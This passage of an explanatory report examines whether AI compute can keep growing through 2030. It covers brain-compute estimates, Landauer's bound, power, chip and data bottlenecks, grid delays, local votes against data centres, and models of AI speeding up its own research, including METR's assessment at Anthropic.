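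But he also wrote that HPCG greatly overstated what a large machine could do for deep learning, which needs even more communication. That was badly wrong. Meta's 32,000 GPUs together did about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in real training, more than 500 times the 2026 HPCG record. They worked with much less precise numbers than HPCG does, but neural networks turned out not to need the extra precision.

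Measured by peak 8-bit speed, about 543,000 H100s would match Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's Colossus 2 site alone would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. If the site ran at 20% of its peak, as Meta's hardware did, it would reach about half of Dettmers's estimate. The target has therefore already been met, is one doubling away, or is 33 years off, depending on how one measures computing.

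The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to Dettmers's brain estimate itself in 2021. Dettmers had multiplied the number of connections on a neuron by the number of its branches, as if every connection needed a separate calculation with every branch. Most connections aren't on any given branch, so Byrnes thought the two numbers should be added. He also thought a simulation could keep a running summary of a neuron's recent past instead of combining five past moments with five others, as Dettmers had. Most connections are silent at any moment, which further reduces the computation needed. Together these changes make the estimate about 50,000 times smaller.

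Byrnes offered this as a criticism of the calculation, not as his own estimate. But if it is roughly right, the target was about 2.15 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and the supercomputer now leading the HPCG list has just passed it.

Dettmers had anticipated a different objection, that good algorithms might need less computing than the brain does. He called this arrogant, since nobody knew how the brain learns, and said no one could disprove it. Only success could settle the matter, but AI that speeds up AI research on hardware this far from his 2015 target is early evidence for the objection.

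He still held this view five years later, when he wrote in a comment under the name tim_dettmers that AGI would be physically impossible on ordinary computers. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, a surface can shed only so much heat, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected chips to hit all these limits within a couple of years and thought "two orders of magnitude of additional capability", or a hundredfold gain, realistic. He didn't say how to measure capability. If he meant computing power, developers have passed his limit, because training compute rose 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the record for the largest data centre has since grown more than tenfold.

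### The projected price of fewer errors

The same year, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much computing it takes to reduce an AI model's errors. According to its theoretical analysis, the computing needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and in very flexible models the two have to grow together. The error rate is, at best, inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computing.

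In practice, reducing errors took far more computing. The team collected 1,058 research papers and compared error rates with the computing used. For ImageNet, a test in which a program names the object in a photograph, computing rose with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the errors took about 500 times as much. An estimate based on the hardware researchers reported using gave roughly the fourteenth power.

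The best program at the time had an error rate of 11.5%, and training it took about 10²³ operations and $1 million. To get to 5%, the researchers projected:

(11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ ≈ 116,000 times as much computing

That comes to about 10²⁸ operations and $100 billion. A second formula that fitted the past data about as well gave a cost of $10¹⁹, many times the output of the world economy.

A later result from Google provides a partial check on this projection. In 2022 Jiahui Yu and colleagues reached an error rate of 9.0% with a model called CoCa. Under the fourteenth-power formula, this should have taken about 31 times as much computing as the 2020 record and cost about $30 million. They trained the model on 2,048 Google chips for about five days, in which the chips could have done at most about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. That time would have cost less than $1 million at Google's list prices. The projection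 was too high by a factor of ten or more.

Thompson and colleagues wouldn't have been very surprised, since they said that nobody was likely to spend the sums in their table and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods. They also estimated that three years of better algorithms helped as much as a tenfold increase in computing, which would account for a factor of nearly five by 2022. People did change their methods, whereas the projection, like the World3 scenarios, showed what would happen if they changed nothing.

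The team also considered $100 billion prohibitive. Nesov now expects individual training systems to cost about that much. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the 2020 figure was the cost of getting better at one task, while a company can use a training system to train many models, each of which can do thousands of tasks. Nesov thinks that once systems reach that cost, unless AI agents become reliable, money will run short and computing will grow only about as fast as chips improve, which is the situation Dettmers describes.

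### Landauer's bound

Some limits don't depend on methods or budgets. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. The distinction between the two cases disappears from the computer, and the surroundings have to absorb it as heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins:

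1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

So one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, applies this to chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) by estimating how many bits an operation erases. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for steps in between, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Present chips manage about 10¹³, so they could become about three million times more efficient.

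The bound also casts doubt on Dettmers's figure for the brain, as a reader of his 2015 post noticed. The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that is enough to erase 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or to do 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations at 10 bits each, which is below Dettmers's minimum. A brain isn't a digital chip, so imitating one could still take 10²¹ operations a second. But the figure would then reflect how hard neurons are to imitate, and would be a poor guide to how much computation intelligence requires.

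Landauer's bound applies only to erasing bits. It doesn't cover moving data across a chip, which is what worries Dettmers, so real chips may stop improving long before they get near the bound. In principle, engineers could get below the bound with reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, but nobody has built a useful one for AI.

### How much room is left?

Forethought uses the bound in a wider estimate of how far effective compute could rise. It gives the results in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and describes the work as a rough research note.

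| Source of growth | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 | AI can learn far more efficiently than a person does |
| Better chips of the present kind | About 2 | Epoch AI's estimate of a 200-fold gain is right |
| Better chips of any kind, in total | About 6 | Chips approach Landauer's bound |
| More chips, on Earth | About 5 | Solar power supplies thousands of times today's energy, and AI takes a far larger share of electricity |

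These are ceilings. Forethought sets aside regulation and other human constraints, and says that progress could slow well before it reaches them.

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought compares an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations with a guess, based on earlier models, that training the then-unreleased GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If each operation is as useful to the model as to the person, software could improve by five orders of magnitude just by matching people. Forethought adds four to ten more because people spend little of their lives studying and the brain did not evolve for efficient learning. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

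The first five orders of magnitude depend on a disputed estimate of how fast the brain computes. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations assumes the brain does about 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ a second, a lifetime of learning would take 10³⁰ operations, ten times as many as the imagined GPT-6. The model would then already be the more efficient learner, and the room left for software gains would shrink to between three and nine orders of magnitude, which would still be at least a thousandfold gain on the same chips.

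### Which limit comes first?

A limit matters to a ten-year forecast only if developers can reach it within ten years. If the energy efficiency of chips doubled every two years, it would rise 32-fold by 2036. Chips would reach Epoch AI's 200-fold improvement in about 15 years and Landauer's bound in about 43.

The growth of data centres can't continue for nearly that long. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, by 2036 it would be about 145,000 times what it is today. Even with chips 32 times as efficient, the site would need about 4,700 gigawatts, more than the world's average electricity use today. Something other than Landauer's bound will slow this trend before 2036.

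Whether Dettmers is right affects when the slowdown comes. Suppose no single site can ever draw more than 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of all the electricity Americans use. The record would reach that ceiling in 3.8 years if chips stopped improving today, and in 5.4 years if their efficiency kept doubling every two years. On these assumptions, whether GPUs can still improve changes the date of the slowdown by about 19 months. The height of the ceiling matters more, and it depends on how fast companies can get power and chips and how much they are willing to spend.

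## Can electricity, chips and memory keep pace to 2030?

To estimate how long AI can keep growing at its recent speed, forecasters look for the input that will run short first. They choose a target, such as a training run of a certain size, and work out how many chips and how much memory, power, data and money it would take. They then estimate how much of each input one developer could obtain by the target date, and how large a run that amount would support. The smallest of these runs is the forecast, and the input that limits it is called the binding constraint.

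*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the fullest example of this bottleneck method. In it, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. The largest training runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of fourfold growth would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030.

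### From a compute target to a list of inputs

The number of chips follows from how much arithmetic each one can do. An H100 running at 20% of its peak 8-bit speed, as Meta's did, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 10²² in 300 days:

2 × 10²⁹ ÷ 10²² = 20 million H100s

Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same. No developer can buy every chip, so if the best-supplied developer gets a fifth of them, the world needs about 100 million H100 equivalents. The actual number of chips would be smaller because each newer chip counts as more than one H100.

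For power, the study started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. With its share of cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so the whole system needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but by then chips should be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and runs should last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

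The study gives this as 6 gigawatts, about as much as four million Americans use.

Data needs grow more slowly than compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a common rule is to use 20 tokens per parameter. Together these give:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP therefore needs about 800 trillion tokens. The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion.

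The study put the cost of the hardware at hundreds of billions of dollars but did not predict whether anyone would pay it. Epoch AI has since estimated that a data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a 6-gigawatt site would cost about $180 billion.

### How much of each input could one developer get?

The next step was to estimate the supply of each input in 2030 and convert it back into a training run.

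| Input | Needed for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Estimated supply for one run | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 6 GW | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 6 GW | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips, including their memory | 20 million H100s | 20–400 million | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 800 trillion tokens | 400–20,000 trillion | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

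A 5-gigawatt site can reach the target, even though the earlier sum gave 6, if the run lasts more than 300 days.

The estimate for several sites is based on forecasts by utilities and analysts. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise that to about 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which ordinary computing would use 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

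Sites that train one model together have to combine their results after every batch of data. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each exchange would take about 0.11 seconds, which allows about 240 million exchanges in 300 days. Epoch AI judged that this was enough, and that companies could lay the extra fibre for a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

AI chips were short in 2024 because there wasn't enough memory or enough capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. Factories could make enough processors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, needed only about 5% of one production line's capacity for that year's H100s. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Its makers had sold nearly all they could produce until 2026. Much of their growth came from switching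 production away from ordinary computer memory, which leaves less for phones and laptops. The study expected output of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

Data was the least certain input. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. To reach the target, a developer would have to add images, video or AI-generated text.

Finding the smallest supply is harder when every estimate is a range. If four inputs each have an independent 80% chance of being sufficient, all four will suffice only 41% of the time. The study simulated many combinations of supplies and assumed that they tend to rise together, because a boom that funds chip factories also funds power. In the simulations, power was the most likely to run short first, followed by chips.

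### What later estimates changed

A year later, the same group and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, forecast in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that the largest training run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The upper figure is so high mainly because developers may stop making runs longer. A company that trains for a year finishes with year-old methods, so Epoch AI now expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. If runs don't get longer at all, the 2024 calculation gives 17 gigawatts instead of 5.6. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that this growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

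The range of 4 to 16 gigawatts is an estimate of how much power developers will want if their trends continue. The 2025 paper did not model in detail whether utilities could supply that much. The earlier range of 2 to 45 gigawatts is an estimate of how much power one developer could get, so the newer range does not revise it.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also extends current trends. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on hardware costing about $200 billion. It also projects that the compute used by the largest training runs will grow four- to fivefold a year, while the world's total AI computing capacity grows only 2.3-fold. This is possible for now because a single run uses only about 2.5% of the total. But that share would almost double every year and pass 70% by 2030, so the two trends can't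 continue together for much longer than that.

### Is the forecast on track?

So far, the power capacity of the largest single site is growing fast enough to reach 6 gigawatts by the start of 2030, in time for a long training run that year. The 2024 study projected that a single site would have between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030. The largest, New Carlisle, passed 1 gigawatt four years early and has about 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling. Reaching 6 gigawatts in time would require the largest site's capacity to grow by about 65% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 130% a year.

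Chip supply is also ahead of pace. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had tripled in a year. To reach 100 million by the start of 2030, the stock would need to grow only 50% a year.

Actual training runs are harder to check because leading companies now publish little about them. Fourfold growth from 2024 implies a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the hardware for a larger run exists. Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. At 20% of peak speed, that many chips could do nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, almost five times what the trend requires.

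The next year will probably look like a slowdown. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. From there, capacity would have to double every ten months to reach 20 million by the start of 2030, which is slower than the recent pace of doubling every seven months.

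Power at the largest single sites may grow more slowly than it has recently. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 gigawatts for its computers in the second quarter of 2028. If the record for a single site kept growing at its recent pace, it would be about 3.6 gigawatts by then. Companies may still start a bigger project, or train one model across two or three sites of Fairwater's size.

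Money and total chip output look like bigger obstacles in the last years of the decade. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the last figure at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If OpenAI keeps quadrupling its computing power each year, it will pass the equivalent of 20 million H100s before the end of 2027, although about half of its computing serves users and much of the rest goes to experiments.

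OpenAI and Anthropic can grow this fast partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, they had 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation. If their computing quadruples every year while the world total triples, Epoch AI calculates, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the industry's capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

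Spending is already straining the builders' finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The forecast therefore looks sound until about 2028, but the final two years depend on investors and on sites that nobody has started to build.

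### Waiting for the grid

The largest data centres can now go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Connecting new power plants to the grid takes much longer. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) reports that the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found a median wait of five years for plants that opened in 2025.

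Data centres wait in a separate queue, which is also very long. In October 2025, developers in Texas were seeking grid connections for 143.5 gigawatts of data centres, while the grid's highest demand ever was 85.9 gigawatts. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of American data-centre projects to take longer than the one or two years their developers hope for.

The queues are long partly because of their own rules. Grid operators take requests in order and charge almost nothing for them, so developers file speculative requests and sometimes ask for several places for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force the operator to restudy the projects further back in the queue, because the earlier studies assumed upgrades that will no longer happen. One wind farm's bill for grid upgrades rose from $33.5 million to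 $99 million after it started operating. Mills (2026), in *The AI race is hitting an energy wall*, reports that about 2,600 gigawatts of generation and storage are waiting for connections, more than twice what the grid has now, but many of those projects will never be built.

Long lead times are a bigger problem when demand grows quickly. If a developer's power needs grow 2.2-fold a year and a grid connection takes five years, the developer has to apply today for 52 times as much power as it now uses. Few companies could justify a firm order that large, and most utilities would want a large deposit before building the capacity to fill it.

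Many developers want to avoid the wait for grid power by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of turbines. But turbines are also scarce. Mother Jones (2025) reported that GE Vernova, the leading American manufacturer, had roughly a decade of orders to fill. That backlog covers all the company's promised work, so a particular customer may wait much less than ten years.

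By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. This shows that working computing power is scarce, but not whether the shortage is in chips, memory or electricity, because the rent covers all three. A better test is whether any of them is sitting unused. If electricity were the binding constraint, chips would pile up in warehouses. The cloud company CoreWeave said that installing new hardware took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which suggests that it had electricity available. This is weak evidence about the industry, though, because a company that expects to lack electricity may not order the chips.

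### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, some towns banned data centres outright and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what New Carlisle can supply to its computers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters were worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion.

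Their worry about bills has some basis. A Cornell University study of four grids found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025 (described in Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

Local opposition was slowing construction before the votes. Mills reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 projects that companies had cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them to local opposition. Epoch AI had mentioned politics as a possible obstacle in its 2024 study but didn't quantify it.

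A ban in one town mostly sends the developer to another, but a state could do much more. Texas has OpenAI's largest site, in Abilene. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during her campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Some newly elected Democrats in Congress want a national moratorium. Utilities don't seem to expect one yet. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) notes that Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan after the votes and that the Texas grid company Oncor was planning to spend 20% more.

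### Is electricity scarce, or only late?

Goldman Sachs expects data centres' demand for power to rise by 170% worldwide between 2025 and 2030. Jason Tofsky, one of its bankers, says "Power is probably the forever bottleneck." CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also identifies electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing. Similar forecasts have been badly wrong before, including one in 1999 about the internet's demand for power. This time, however, PJM, which runs the largest American grid, has already failed to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand, in 2025, and the operator of the main Texas grid forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028.

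A popular comparison of growth rates overstates the strain that data centres put on the US grid, because they still use a small share of its capacity. Since 2000, the power going to data centres has grown by 19% a year and the grid's capacity by 2%, according to the insurance broker Howden. But data centres took only about 5% of that capacity in 2025, so 19% growth adds demand equal to about 1% of the grid's capacity each year, half of what the grid itself adds. At these rates, their share would reach about 11% by 2030. That would still be a heavy load, especially since electric cars, heating and new factories account for about half of the growth in demand.

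Works in Progress argues that America has enough energy and that the only problem is connecting it. The national totals support this. American power plants can produce about 1,200 gigawatts at once but averaged 477 in 2023. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because solar panels produce nothing at night, but much of it exists because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest.

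A data centre that can cut its use during those hours therefore needs much less new equipment. A Duke University study, described by Mother Jones, found that cutting annual power use by 0.5% could make room for nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants. A data centre would save that much by shutting down completely for 44 hours a year. Its owner would lose 0.5% of the chips' working time, a small loss in exchange for connecting years earlier.

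Reform could shorten the queue for grid connections. Works in Progress proposes that operators auction places in it, so that developers with the best projects go first. It also recommends the Texas practice of connecting plants before grid upgrades are finished, provided they switch off when lines are full. Texas's grid operator moves projects through its queue faster than any other in America.

The two sides are closer than "forever bottleneck" suggests. Goldman Sachs itself argues in *Bridging the Gap* that flexible data centres could act as a "shock absorber" for the grid. The National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank, says the United States can technically expand gas production, pipelines and plants fast enough, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Those obstacles can still delay anyone waiting for a grid connection.

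Flexibility is also limited because developers can use the spare capacity only once. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, the US energy secretary's advisory board found that flexible demand helps but doesn't remove the need for power that is always available. Epoch AI thinks American AI could need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030. If other new users took half of the 100 gigawatts in the Duke estimate, the other half would just about meet AI's needs. So until 2030 the problem looks mostly like a delay in delivering power. If demand keeps doubling, in the early 2030s the country would need far more power plants as well as better ways to connect them.

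### What a two-year delay would do

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year because its power supply grows 2.86-fold and its chips' work per watt grows 1.4-fold. If all the new power it expected from 2027 onwards arrives two years late, the developer can increase its compute during those two years only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones.

| End of year | Compute with power on time (2026 = 1) | Compute with power two years late |
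|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 |
| 2027 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 2028 | 16 | 2 |
| 2029 | 64 | 8 |
| 2030 | 256 | 31 |

Starting from 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the developer would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸ in 2030, an eighth of the 2 × 10²⁹ target. Compute would still grow about 2.4-fold a year on average. Because better chips make up part of the loss, the developer would reach the target about a year and a half late, in mid-2032. The example leaves out gains from better algorithms. If factories kept making chips during the delay and the missing power then arrived all at once, the developer could catch up sooner.

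The computing power a dollar buys has been doubling about every two years, so a $30,000 H100 that sits unused for two years for lack of electricity loses about half its value. The gas generating capacity needed to run it normally costs about $1,500, so a developer can afford to pay several times the usual price for a turbine to avoid the delay. Paying more moves the developer ahead of other buyers but doesn't increase the supply of turbines in the short run, so the longest delays will probably fall on buyers who can't pay as much.

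## Could AI speed up its own development without more hardware?

A shortage of power or chips matters less if developers can get more out of the chips they already have. Singularity forecasters think AI could make these improvements itself. If AI finds better algorithms for training and running AI, the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which can then find still better algorithms. This is the software feedback loop, which applies I. J. Good's 1965 argument to software without changing the hardware.

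In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought splits the loop into three stages. First, a more capable AI does more research work. Second, that work raises total research effort, which also depends on how much computing is available for experiments. Third, greater effort produces a more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any stage, because the AI may help only with easy tasks, its ideas may have to wait for chips, or the remaining discoveries may be much harder to make.

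### The returns parameter

The simplest version of the loop assumes that AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed and experiments cause no delay. Let S be the level of software, measured by how much AI work the chips can do. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times S doubles when total research effort to date doubles:

S is proportional to (total research effort so far)^r

S also determines how much research the chips do each month, so the two relationships combine into a growth equation:

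growth rate of S = constant × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above one, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below one, discoveries get harder faster than the AI researchers get better, and growth slows. The equation also gives the length of each doubling:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months.

| r | First five doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
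|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 6.0, 4.9, 4.0, 3.3, 2.7 | 2.4 years |
| 1.0 | 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6.0, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12.0 | 12.3 years |

At r = 1.4, even an endless series of doublings would take only 33 months. No real program can become infinitely good, so r must eventually fall below one. Forethought roughly estimates that algorithms could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, which suggests that r could fall below one very late. At r = 0.8 there is no runaway, but software still improves a thousandfold in about 12 years.

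Estimates of r range from below one to above one. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared research effort with software gains in several fields, and estimated r at about 0.8 for chess programs and about 1.4 for image recognition. When Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the loop in 2025, they used starting values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

The range is wide partly because nobody records research effort directly, so researchers have to infer it from measures such as the number of people publishing in a field. They also have to decide how much past progress to credit to computing, which grew along with the number of researchers. If labour and computing contributed equally, an r of 1.4 becomes 0.7 once the number of chips is fixed, because only half of the research input can still grow.

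### Research needs experiments

The main objection to AI speeding up its own development on existing hardware is that testing ideas takes computing power. AI researchers don't know whether an idea works until they train a model with it, so a million automated researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists measure how serious such a bottleneck is with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is zero, research follows a fixed recipe, like a cake that needs two eggs however many cooks there are. If σ is high, clever researchers can make up for having few chips. With equal weight on labour L and computing C, research effort is:

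effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of L × C. If computing stays fixed while AI multiplies research labour, effort rises as follows:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

When σ is below one, adding labour can increase effort only up to a limit. In the top row, effort can at most double.

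Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One method gave about 2.6, which would mean that labour can easily replace computing, and the other gave roughly zero, which would mean that labour can't replace it at all.

The two methods count computing differently. The first counts arithmetic operations. As these got cheaper, the companies bought far more of them per researcher, which makes it look easy to substitute computing for researchers. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the companies couldn't run many more full-size experiments, even with much more computing.

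The disagreement is therefore about how large an experiment has to be. If researchers can test ideas on small models, better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs and ease the bottleneck, but they don't ease it if some ideas work only at full scale. Data from four companies can't settle this, especially since none of them had anything close to a thousandfold increase in research labour.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

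More direct evidence came in November 2026, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

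A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her argument has three steps:

- Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit a year, doubling the total from two to four without extra compute requires three units from algorithms. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.
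- Finding algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ = 1, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the figure may be around 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12 times, which seems to confirm her result, though self-reports are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing and previous research showing that people answer such questions badly. Estimates for programming alone also varied widely. In August, Lifland and colleagues noted a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected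 AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic survey from April had given an average of four times.

METR's estimate, if correct, is evidence against the tightest version of the bottleneck objection. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, research effort could never more than double, but Cotra's first step needs algorithms to advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Davidson agrees that the estimate counts against the extreme view but points out that it doesn't test more moderate ones. Experiments might cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and nobody would have hit that cap yet. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

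### Was it really AI?

The blogger nostalgebraist, replying to METR's report in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and error to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, and then by about as much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year or so later.

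Some of the public evidence supports this. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, as one would expect if Anthropic was partly catching up. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

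A sudden jump could also look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fits well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones that METR added.

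METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI explains most of the acceleration now. The public can't check the reasons for this claim. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said the removed information could help its competitors. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

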